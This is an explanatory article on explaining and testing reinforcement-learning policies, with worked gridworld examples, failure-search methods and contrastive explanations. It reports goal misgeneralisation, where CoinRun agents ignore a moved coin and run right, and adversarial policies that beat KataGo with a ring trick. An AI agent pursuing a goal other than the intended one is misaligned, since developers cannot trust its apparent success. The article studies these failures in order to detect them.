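# Explaining reinforcement-learning policies by tracing the consequences of their actions

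## Background: policies, returns and explanations after training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the step. Over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have trained programs this way to play Go and StarCraft, control robots and drive simulated cars. In most modern systems, training produces a neural network with too many parameters for anyone to read, so a developer can watch the finished agent brake at a junction without knowing why.

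Explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain why an agent acts as it does. Many of its methods examine the agent's inputs, and some examine its training history. Consequence-based methods instead show what the agent's actions lead to, usually by running the trained agent from chosen situations and comparing the results.

### A small gridworld

A grid of nine cells is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The agent starts in C1 and has to reach C3.

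| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | floor | floor | floor |
| **B** | floor | ice | floor |
| **C** | start | hole | goal |

At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, and a move off the edge leaves it where it is. Entering the goal gives a reward of +10, falling into the hole gives −10, and any other move gives −1. The run ends at the goal or in the hole. Moves have the expected effect everywhere except on the ice, where the agent slides down into the hole with probability 0.2 whichever direction it picks.

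This is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of such a task. It consists of a set of states (here the cells), a set of actions (the four moves), a transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

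A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It may fix one action per state or give each action a probability. A rollout is one run of a policy from a chosen state, recorded as a trajectory of states, actions and rewards. The return is the total reward that the agent collects from some time $t$ onwards, with each later reward discounted once more:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

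Take a policy that walks around the ice: up, up, right, right, down, down. It earns −1 five times and then +10. With $\gamma = 0.9$ its return from the start is

$$G_0 = -(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561) + 0.59049 \times 10 = 1.81$$

The shorter route runs up, right, right, down, and crosses the ice. Its return is 4.58 if the agent doesn't slip and −10 if it does, so its average return is 0.8 × 4.58 + 0.2 × (−10) = 1.66. The detour is slightly better on average, even though the icy route has the higher return four times out of five. The ranking also depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the goal's reward shrinks faster with distance, and the detour's return drops to −0.08, below the icy route's average of 0.50.

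The Q-value, written $q^{\pi}(s, a)$, is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$ from then on.

In B1, the cell above the start, the detour policy goes up, and (back at $\gamma = 0.9$) the Q-value of that action is 3.12. The Q-value of going right is 2.96, provided that the policy's rule for the ice is to keep going right:

$$q^{\pi}(\text{B1}, \text{right}) = -1 + 0.9 \times [0.8 \times (-1 + 0.9 \times 10) + 0.2 \times (-10)] = 2.96$$

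This second number depends on what the policy would do in a cell that the agent never enters when it follows the policy from C1. Many training algorithms, including the widely used Q-learning, improve estimates of these quantities from experience, so the number an agent stores is a prediction and can be wrong.

### Explaining a policy after training

Some policies can be understood by reading them, such as a small decision tree that maps speed and distance to "brake" or "coast". The literature calls these policies intrinsically interpretable. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training and leaves the policy unchanged. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) describes such explanations as treating the policy as a black box. They therefore suit neural networks that already perform well and that developers don't want to rebuild.

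One common post-hoc technique trains a decision tree to imitate the network and then presents the tree. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that the reader then studies an approximation rather than the original policy. The tree also learns only from the states in its example runs, so it may go wrong in new ones. A rollout avoids the first problem because the original policy produces it.

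Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one decision, such as going up in B1, while a global explanation describes the policy as a whole, for instance that the agent avoids the ice wherever possible. Consequence-based explanations can be either. Comparing two futures from a single state is local, while a collection of rollouts from many states can describe the whole policy. Gajcin and Dusparic classify methods that contrast outcomes as local, post-hoc and model-agnostic (applicable to any kind of policy), and summaries of an agent's behaviour as global.

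A trajectory does not fit neatly into this scheme because it includes more than one decision but does not cover the whole policy. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, puts explanations of sequences in their own category. The survey covers papers up to 2024, of which 176 explain a policy, 90 explain a single action and only 13 explain a sequence of interactions. Saulières suspects the last number is so small because the field was influenced by research on classifiers, where there is only a single output or the whole model to explain.

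### Three questions about a trained agent

Suppose a developer sees the agent go up in B1 and asks why. The developer may want to know which inputs drove the action, which training data shaped it, or what the action leads to.

Saliency maps address the question about inputs by highlighting the parts of an image that mattered to the agent's choice. One way to make them is to blur a patch of the image and measure how much the policy's output changes. Feature attribution does something similar for numerical inputs. A popular version uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time.

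*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a car at a junction where a road sign shows the direction of the destination and its distance. The car turns left or right at random when the sign is hidden and always turns right when it is visible, so seeing the sign raises the probability of a right turn by 0.5. Shapley values divide this increase between the direction and the distance. If the car uses only the direction, the direction gets the full 0.5. If either piece of information would be enough on its own, each gets 0.25.

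The question about training data concerns the agent's past experience. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, trained a driving agent in a simulator and logged every update to its table of Q-values, which let them replay the training exactly with chosen experiences left out. In one state the agent steered left and braked instead of accelerating straight ahead. They traced this choice to a single event in training episode 435, when the car accelerated straight ahead from that state and left the road. The update cut that action's value from 41.65 to 32.53. Removing the event from the log changed the agent's preference from steering left and braking, by a margin of 6.14, to accelerating straight ahead, by 1.49. When Irfan and colleagues kept the event but deleted its penalty, the agent still preferred to steer left and brake, but by only 0.48.

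Exact replay is possible because this agent is tabular. For neural networks, researchers usually have to estimate a record's influence. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) does this for an agent's actions and returns, and *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) examines how far such estimates can be trusted for language models. Both replay and estimation explain where a preference came from, but finding out what would happen if the trained car accelerated straight ahead now requires running it from its current state.

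The junction example shows why this question about consequences needs separate treatment. Both roads from the junction reach the destination and are equally long, so the sign determines which way the car turns but does not affect how far it travels. A passenger told only that the car turned right because of the sign would have a correct explanation of the action but would not know that the turn made no difference to the distance. Beechey and colleagues therefore distinguish between an agent's behaviour, its outcomes and predictions of those outcomes. Their method attributes outcomes to input features, whereas consequence-based methods use the outcomes themselves as the explanation.

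In the gridworld, such an explanation of "up" in B1 would show the detour alongside several crossings of the ice, some of which end in the hole. Many methods use the comparison to answer a contrastive question ("why up and not right?"). Others vary where the run begins. For example, *REACT* (Altmann et al., 2024) searches for starting states from which a trained policy behaves unusually.

Work of this kind is the smaller part of the field. Among methods for explaining a single action, Saulières counts 54 works based on the importance of input features and 31 based on expected outcomes. Only five of those 31 present the outcome as a sequence. Surveys categorise the field differently, however. Milani and colleagues divide it into feature importance, the learning process together with the task's components, and long-term behaviour. These categories are close to the three questions above but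 not identical. Their survey places a method that displays the agent's predicted future path under the learning process, while Saulières places it under expected outcomes.

### What tracing consequences requires

Tracing the consequences of a policy's actions requires, at a minimum, a way to give the policy a state and get back an action. Access to the network's weights is often unnecessary. It also requires a source of consequences, which is harder to obtain. Common sources are a simulator, a learned model of the environment, and recordings of earlier runs.

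A simulator is the most direct option. It must let the user place the agent in a chosen state, and if chance affects the outcome, it must be run many times. The return of 1.66 for crossing the ice is an average over crossings that each return either 4.58 or −10. Ten crossings in a row will all succeed about 11% of the time, and a developer who saw only those ten would conclude that the ice was safe.

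Often there is no adequate simulator, and experimenting on the real system is expensive or dangerous, as in medicine or industrial control. A second model, usually called a world model, can instead be trained to predict the next state from the current state and action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) uses this approach. Errors in the world model's predictions carry over into the explanation. A world model trained on the ten lucky crossings would predict that the agent crosses the ice safely every time. Small errors can also grow along the trajectory, because each predicted state is used to make the next prediction.

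Recorded runs contain no invented transitions, but they cover only what happened. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) note in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* that methods for finding the decisive moments in an agent's behaviour from previously collected trajectories depend on the quality of the collection for their accuracy, and offer little on states outside it. In the gridworld, for example, logs of the detour policy starting from C1 contain no visit to B2, so they hold no information about what would follow from going right in B1, which is what the developer wanted to know.

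### Faithfulness and usefulness

An explanation can misdescribe the policy or fail to help the person who receives it, and these failures need separate standards.

Faithfulness, which many papers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the policy does and why. Cheng and colleagues describe a common test, which removes the features, states or data points that the explanation marks as critical and checks whether the agent's performance drops. Removing the others should make little difference. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) instead scores an explanation by whether an evaluator can use it to predict the model's behaviour in states the evaluator has not seen.

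The "why" in the definition matters for consequence-based methods because showing an action's consequences accurately doesn't establish the agent's reason for taking it. Rollouts from an accurate simulator correctly show what follows from going up in B1 and from going right. But if the network had merely learned to go up whenever the agent is in column 1 and has room, it would produce the same rollouts, and it would take the same detour after someone had replaced the ice with ordinary floor. A viewer who concluded from the rollouts that the agent goes up *because* the ice is dangerous would then be wrong. Milani and colleagues warn against such plausible but invalid rationalisations because they raise people's trust in an agent without giving them any basis for it.

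An explanation is useful if it helps a particular person do a particular thing, such as finding a fault or deciding when to take over the controls. Its usefulness depends on what that person already knows. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a man who has lung trouble and lives near a waste incinerator. Someone who knows his address needs to hear what the particles from burning waste do to the lungs, while someone who already knows about the particles needs only the address.

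An explanation's usefulness also depends on its purpose. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that an explanation designed for debugging will help a researcher but do nothing to calibrate an end user's trust. The paper also argues that evaluators should measure objectively whether an explanation served its goal, as well as asking people how much they liked it.

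An explanation can meet one standard and fail the other. A list of the action that a large policy takes in every state would be perfectly accurate about its behaviour, but nobody could use it. "It avoids the ice" is easy to remember and would let a person predict every run of the column-1 agent from the usual start, but that person would predict wrongly once the ice was gone.

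## What a high return shows about a policy and what it leaves open

Developers usually check a trained agent by running it many times under its training conditions and averaging the returns. They may also report a success rate, which is the share of runs that complete the task, and a learning curve, which plots the average return against the amount of training. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) observes that most evaluations of reinforcement learning compare mean and median scores across tasks.

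These figures support estimates that nobody could get by reading the network's weights. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated two-legged robot on 1,000 randomly generated courses of rough terrain, and it failed on 1.6% of them. This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0% to 2.6% for its failure rate on terrain from the same generator.

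However, the estimate applies only to terrain from that generator, and it counts failures without describing them. Policies that behave very differently can also have similar average returns. In the gridworld, the detour and the icy route have similar averages, although only the icy route ever ends in the hole. In *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, the extended study of REACT, Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluation by reward mainly reflects optimal behaviour under training conditions and gives little insight into behaviour in new situations.

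### Sixteen decisions fixed, sixty-four open

A count makes this argument precise. Altmann and colleagues use an empty grid with 81 free cells and train the agent from a single starting cell. Suppose that the start and the target are in opposite corners and that every move has its expected effect. The shortest route then takes 16 moves. A deterministic policy assigns one of four actions to each cell except the target, which makes 80 decisions. A perfect run reveals 16 of them and leaves 64 open, so the number of policies that produce exactly this run is

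$$4^{64} = 2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$$

All of these policies earn the highest possible return. Some also reach the target from every other cell, while others push against a wall forever if the agent starts one cell away from the route. Repeating the run gives no further information because every run is identical.

The count shows that a developer can't distinguish between these policies from the run alone, but it doesn't show how likely training is to produce each one. Suppose the perfect run follows two outer walls of the grid. Of the $2^{128}$ policies, only $2^{56}$, or about one in $5 \times 10^{21}$, also take a shortest route from every other cell. If all the policies were equally likely, training from one start would practically never produce an agent that is good everywhere. But they aren't equally likely, because the agent strays from the best route while it is learning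 and gathers experience in other cells. A neural network also uses the same parameters for every cell, so what the agent learns in one cell affects its actions in others. Which policy the developer ends up with depends on the algorithm, the network and the agent's experience.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes three policies that could plausibly result from training in a maze where the start and the goal never move. All three succeed in training. The first always heads for where the goal was during training, even if the goal has moved. The second has memorised the route and moves at random when it starts anywhere else. The third is robust and finds the goal wherever it is.

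To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues constructed example trajectories of each kind in a 20 × 20 grid and calculated the probability that each came from pursuing a goal rather than from a simple rule reacting to the cell ahead. The probability was only 0.07 for the memorised route, but 0.9999 for both the robust policy and the one that went to the wrong place. An observer who checks only whether the agent seems to pursue a goal would therefore not notice that it went to the wrong place.

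Testing the agent from more starting cells rules out more policies. If the developer starts it in each of the 80 cells and it earns the best possible return every time, only $2^{64}$ policies remain, and they differ only in how they choose between equally short routes. The developer then knows everything about the policy that affects its return for this grid and this target, but still doesn't know what the agent would do if the target moved, since every test kept it in the same place.

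### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun, a simple platform game, shows that this can happen even to agents trained on a wide variety of data. Cobbe and colleagues built it for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a single coin at the far right. Software generates the levels, so developers can always test an agent on new ones.

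Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. During training the coin had always been at the end, so going for the coin and going right had earned the same reward. An agent with either habit could have had the same success rate and learning curve. Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for.

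"Going right" was only one possible description of the agent's behavior, since its goal might have been to reach the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The network also had a second output, an estimate of future reward that guided training but did not choose actions. This estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. A developer who had read the estimates instead of running the agent would have concluded that its goal was to reach the wall.

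A score from the new levels would not have made the cause clear either. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a different scoring method and found that a normally trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. When they looked at individual runs, they found the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

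Several remedies are known for the problem in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of training levels had it in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and their agent then handled coins anywhere in the level. But a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze game where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within one corner region, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

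These remedies require the developer to know which feature to vary. Armstrong and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement by letting their agent explore 50 of the altered levels without reward. Their algorithm then produced two candidate goals that both fitted the original training data, and a person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued both goals, without a person choosing, collected it in 65.42%.

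### A superhuman Go program that loses to weak players

In CoinRun the experimenters changed the environment, but the Go program KataGo failed under unchanged rules, against an opponent that made only legal moves. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and before each move it searches through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The researchers could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

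Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary. This one built a small group of stones, let KataGo surround it, and then surrounded KataGo's ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until the ring was lost. The new adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo used 10 million visits per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

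The adversary loses to amateurs, even though it beats a program far stronger than any of them. Wang and colleagues chose Go partly because it seemed hard to attack, since a program that improves by playing against itself should discover its own weaknesses. But self-play covers only the positions that two copies of the same program tend to reach, and Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions.

Later training taught KataGo to resist the original attack but did not make it secure. Since December 2022, KataGo's developer has started a small fraction of its training games from positions that contain such rings, and the resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries, one of which won 56% of games against KataGo's strongest network of May 2024, even at 65,536 visits. They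 also put their own copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. The final version lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had seen, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation spent on the defended program, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. Replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer did not remove the weakness.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring. Tseng and colleagues note that people see only subtle differences between them and can easily learn to defend against them all. KataGo's results against the old adversary were accurate but did not show that it was vulnerable to these variants. A person who had watched the lost games and noticed the ring would have known what to try next.

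KataGo is still strong in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026 (*ETNews*, 2026), but he played with a two-stone handicap in his favour (*Segye Ilbo*, 2026).

### Searching for failures automatically

Langosco and colleagues had an idea of what might go wrong before they moved the coin, and Wang and colleagues had to train an opponent. Software testers have developed more general methods that search for failures with less effort.

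Tappler and colleagues first ignore the trained agent and search for any sequence of actions that solves the task. Their program tries actions one at a time, and whenever it reaches an unsafe state, it goes back and tries another. The places where it had to turn back are useful because they are close to danger. Tappler and colleagues call them boundary states. Failure can still be avoided from a boundary state, but at least one action may lead to a state from which no policy can avoid it. In the gridworld, C1 is a boundary state because the hole is one step to the right.

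When chance affects the outcome, the program has to repeat each action. If the rarest outcome has probability $p$, the number of repetitions needed to see it with confidence $c$ is

$$n = \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}$$

The ice has a slipping probability of 0.2, so 90% confidence takes 11 attempts, one more than the ten lucky crossings described earlier.

The testers then replay the solution up to a boundary state, or to a point a few steps before or after it, and hand control to the trained policy. If the policy often fails from there, they have found a weak point. To test performance more broadly, they make many altered versions of the solution, start the agent from states along them, and compare its average return with what the altered solutions earn from the same states. They can do this without knowing the optimal policy. Tappler and colleagues applied the method to agents that play Super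 Mario Bros.

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian et al., 2022) searches among whole episodes instead, to judge whether an agent is safe to deploy. Its method, STARLA, starts from a varied sample of episodes, some with faults and some without, and improves it with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm combines parts of different episodes, makes occasional changes, and favours the resulting episodes that a machine-learning model predicts are likely to contain a fault.

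Fuzz testing, a standard technique for finding bugs in software, feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the input is usually the starting state or the layout of the environment. MDPFuzz, by Pang and colleagues, alters starting configurations and runs the policy from each. It uses a statistical model of the states covered so far to guide the search towards new ones. Kang and colleagues report that a later replication, *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz* (2025), found that simpler rules often detected more crashes than this guidance.

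Kang and colleagues compared an updated MDPFuzz with four newer methods and with random testing. Each method had 12 hours per environment, and every experiment ran five times. The environments were a car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the walking robot, and the driving simulator CARLA. A crash counted only if a separately trained, more robust policy completed the task from the same configuration, which excludes situations that no agent could have handled. The table shows the average number of distinct crashes and, for CARLA, the number of clusters the crash trajectories formed.

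| Method | How it chooses tests | Valley car | Walking robot | CARLA | Clusters in CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | draws configurations at random | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz (updated) | quickly alters known configurations | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | looks for crashes that differ in behaviour | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | generates configurations with a diffusion model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 10.4 |
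| CureFuzz | favours scenarios that a network predicts badly | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | stops runs that resemble earlier ones | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in every environment, but on the valley car its lead over random testing was only about 2%. In CARLA, its counts varied widely between repetitions, and its crashes were so similar that they formed only two clusters. A developer who wanted to know the different ways the car fails would have learned more from random testing, though it found about half as many crashes. The methods also rarely found crashes from the same starting configurations, so a developer who uses only one will miss much of what the others find.

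*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches for varied situations that expose weaknesses in agents playing with or against others. Unlike the attack on KataGo, MADRID does not require training an adversary.

### Validation, testing and explanation

Validating a policy means checking whether it performs well, testing it means trying to make it fail, and explaining it means saying what it does and why. In CoinRun, running the agent on new levels with the coin in its usual place is validation. Finding a level where it misses the coin is a successful test. The finding that the agent moves right regardless of the coin, and even continues through the wall, is an explanation because it accounts for both the agent's successes and its failures and lets someone predict what the agent will do on the next level.

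The activities overlap in practice. When Kang and colleagues examined the clusters of the walking robot's crashes, they found that in one the robot fell forwards after losing stable support at low speed, and in another it fell backwards after failing to recover its footing. The list of crashes therefore also partly described the policy. Some explanations also come close to validation, since they give reasons to think the agent chose the best available path.

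Testing and explanation still have different aims, which lead to different choices of what to run and what to show. A tester can discard every run that succeeds. Altmann and colleagues distinguish REACT from the work of Tappler, Zolfagharian and Pang because testing prioritises failures, while REACT is meant to show ordinary behaviour alongside edge cases. A policy with no failures may also need explaining, as with the car that turned right at a junction where both roads were equally long.

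For some users, validation is enough. If a warehouse robot always travels from the same dock to the same shelf, across a floor like the 81-cell grid, it never enters the other 64 cells, so its policy for them makes no practical difference. If outcomes depend partly on chance, developers can use many runs instead of one, and the resulting estimate can be very good. In the 12-hour experiments, random testing found distinct crashes in 1.81% of 444,764 runs of the walking robot, well within the range estimated from the first 1,000. Returns also let developers compare algorithms on a common scale without interpreting any trajectories. But if the warehouse's owner adds a second dock, the robot's perfect record from the first dock won't show which way it will go from the second.

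## Comparing the agent's action with an alternative

Developers use testing methods to find runs that go wrong. They can also take an ordinary decision, such as going up in B1 of the gridworld, and ask what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Researchers call the agent's actual choice the fact and the alternative the foil. The foil may be a single action, a series of actions or a whole policy.

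Saulières counts six works that compare an agent's sequence of states and actions with one in which at least one action differs. In each case, what the user can learn depends largely on the choice of which alternative to run, from which states, and how the agent continues once it has left its usual path.

### From a question to a foil policy

*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) presents an early method. Its example is a grid in which the agent starts at the bottom left and has to reach the top right. Each step carries a small penalty, which is slightly larger for a step into the forest. Part of the grid contains traps and a monster, which starts moving towards the agent as soon as the agent enters that part. If the agent falls into a trap or is next to the monster, the run ends with a large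 penalty.

The agent's data make a poor explanation because they consist of coordinates, a few facts about neighbouring tiles, and numerical rewards. Van der Waa and colleagues therefore add two translations. A function $\mathbf{k}$ turns each state into a list of concepts, such as "next to a wall", "next to a trap" or "in the forest". A function $\mathbf{t}$ takes these concepts and an action and gives the probability of each outcome, such as reaching the goal, falling into a trap or ending up next to the monster. Classifiers can learn the translations while the agent explores. The agent still learns from the original states and rewards, so the translations don't affect its policy. But as Gajcin and Dusparic point out, people have to choose the concepts, and the explanation can't include a consequence that nobody listed.

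Now suppose the agent goes up and then right, and a user asks why it doesn't go right until it reaches the wall and then up. This question mentions only a few actions, but a simulation needs an action for every state the agent might reach. Van der Waa and colleagues fill in the rest by adding a bonus to the agent's Q-values:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

Here $Q_t$ contains the values the agent has learned and $Q_I$ contains the bonus for the actions in the user's question. The foil policy chooses actions from $Q_f$ the same way the agent chooses them from $Q_t$. If going up from the start has a Q-value of 60 and going right has 45, the foil policy will go right only when the bonus is more than 15. Once the agent reaches the wall, the bonus applies to going up instead.

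A separate round of simulated training produces $Q_I$. In this round, the user's action $a_f$ earns the reward

$$R_I(s_i,a_f) = \frac{\gamma_f}{\gamma}\, w(s_i,s_t)\,\big[R(s_i,a_f)-R(s_i,a_t)\big](1+\epsilon), \qquad w(s_i,s_t) = e^{-\left(d(s_i,s_t)/\sigma\right)^2}$$

The state $s_t$ is the one the user asked about, $s_i$ is a state reached later in the simulation, and $a_t$ is the agent's own action. The number $\epsilon$ sets how strongly the foil policy should prefer the user's action, and $\gamma_f$ is a discount factor for the bonus. The Gaussian weight $w$ shrinks with the distance $d$ from the original state, at a rate set by $\sigma$.

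The formula in the paper doesn't quite work as van der Waa and colleagues intend. When the user's action gives a smaller reward than the agent's, the bracket is negative and the bonus becomes a penalty, so the two terms in the bracket need to be swapped. The bracket also compares immediate rewards, and two ordinary tiles give the same reward even if one leads towards the monster. To change the agent's choice, the bonus has to cover the difference in Q-values.

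With both corrections and $\epsilon = 1$, the bonus at the start is 2 × 15 = 30, and going right wins by 75 to 60. Suppose that $\sigma$ is six tiles, that the difference in Q-values stays at 15 along the way, and that only the immediate bonus counts. Four tiles from the start, the bonus has fallen to 19.2, which is still enough. After five tiles it is just under 15, and the agent returns to its own policy. In general, the user's action wins only while

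$$d < \sigma\sqrt{\ln(1+\epsilon)}$$

If the wall is eight tiles away, the agent returns to its usual behaviour before reaching it, and the user gets an answer to a slightly different question from the one they asked. A larger $\sigma$ or $\epsilon$ would prevent this. Van der Waa and colleagues recommend simulating at least $3\sigma$ steps, by which point the weight is about 0.0001 and the foil policy is practically the same as the agent's.

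The discount factor $\gamma_f$ controls how strictly the foil policy follows the user's question. When $\gamma_f$ is near zero, the agent takes the user's action wherever the bonus is large enough. When it is near one, the agent may first take other actions if they create more opportunities to take the user's. Van der Waa and colleagues prefer this method to forcing the agent to take the user's actions because the simulation still reflects how the agent chooses actions.

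Next, a model of the environment simulates both policies for the same number of steps. Where chance is involved, the simulation can follow the most likely transition each time, or it can keep track of all the possibilities. The translations then turn each trajectory into a set of concepts and outcomes. Suppose the agent's route on van der Waa's grid leads through the forest, and the user's leads past the monster:

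| Policy | Concepts and outcomes along the way |
|---|---|
| Agent's own | next to a forest, in the forest, next to a wall, at the goal |
| Foil | next to a wall, next to a trap, next to the monster |

The explanation can report the set difference, which contains whatever occurs under the agent's policy but not under the foil. Here that is "next to a forest", "in the forest" and "at the goal", which a template turns into a sentence about what the agent will encounter and achieve. The set difference omits the monster, which occurs only under the foil but is probably the fact that would satisfy the user. The symmetric difference includes the monster because it also contains whatever is unique to the foil.

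Sets also omit the order and likelihood of events. In the nine-cell gridworld, the agent most likely crosses the ice without slipping, so the most likely trajectories for going up and going right in B1 both reach the goal. Comparing them would give "on the ice" as the only difference. The hole, which is the reason for the detour, would appear only if the simulation kept the less likely branch, where the agent slips.

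### Which decisions to show

A user who asks a question has already picked the decision to explain. Without a question, a program has to choose from thousands of decisions, most of them dull. A common criterion is the Q-value gap, the difference between the best and the worst action available in a state:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

A large gap means that a mistake would have serious consequences. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give the example of driving. Choosing between two turns in a city matters little if both lead to similar arrival times, but missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay. The measure came from research on teaching, which used it to help decide when a trained program should advise a learner.

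HIGHLIGHTS uses the gap to make a short video summary of an agent. The program runs the agent in simulation, calculates the gap at every step, and keeps the states with the largest gaps so far. Amir and Amir ran 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept five clips of 40 states, each ending ten states after the state with the large gap. After choosing a clip, the program ignored the next 50 states so that the clips wouldn't overlap.

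The most important states in a game are often similar, which can make the clips repetitive. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces it if the new state has a larger gap. A less important state can therefore stay in the summary if no other state there resembles it. Researchers still use the original method as a baseline, for instance in *From Actions to Words* (2025), which summarises policies in text.

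The gap does not always identify the decisions that need explaining. The table gives the Q-values for each cell on the gridworld detour, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and the rule that an agent on the ice keeps going right.

| Cell | Best action | Second-best | Worst | Gap | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1.81 | 0.63 | −10.00 | 11.81 | 1.18 |
| B1 | 3.12 | 2.96 | 0.63 | 2.49 | 0.16 |
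| A1 | 4.58 | 3.12 | 1.81 | 2.77 | 1.46 |
| A2 | 6.20 | 4.58 | 2.96 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| A3 | 8.00 | 6.20 | 4.58 | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| B3 | 10.00 | 8.00 | 2.96 | 7.04 | 2.00 |

A two-state summary would show C1, where the agent avoids the hole, and B3, where it enters the goal. Both choices are easy to understand. B1, where the agent chooses between the detour and the ice, ranks last because the two routes are almost equally good. Some researchers subtract the second-best Q-value instead of the worst, but B1 still ranks last.

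Amir and Amir acknowledge other weaknesses. In a task with many actions, the worst one may be so bad that no agent would consider it, and the gap then measures nothing of interest. The Q-values are also the agent's own estimates, so a poorly trained agent may not recognise the situations that people would find important. They trained their weakest Pac-Man agent for 200 games and their strongest for 2,000, and they suspect that inaccurate Q-values made the weaker agents' summaries less useful.

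Two good agents can also produce nearly identical summaries. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) explains that both agents are likely to consider the same states important and act correctly in them, even if they behave differently elsewhere. Its DISAGREEMENTS algorithm uses an existing policy as the foil. It runs one agent and checks which action the other would take in each state. Whenever the actions differ, the second agent follows its own policy for a few steps before the program returns it to the point of disagreement.

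Amitai and Amir found that when two agents choose different actions, the values of those actions are a poor guide to whether the disagreement matters. Each agent may assign a lower value to the other's action than to its own, yet both may reach similar states a few steps later, as when one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right. Amitai and Amir therefore rank disagreements by how far apart the agents end up.

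### Showing both futures

HIGHLIGHTS clips show what the agent did in an important state but not what the alternative would have led to. COViz (Counterfactual Outcome Visualization) shows both outcomes. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) adapts the DISAGREEMENTS algorithm to compare two actions of a single agent.

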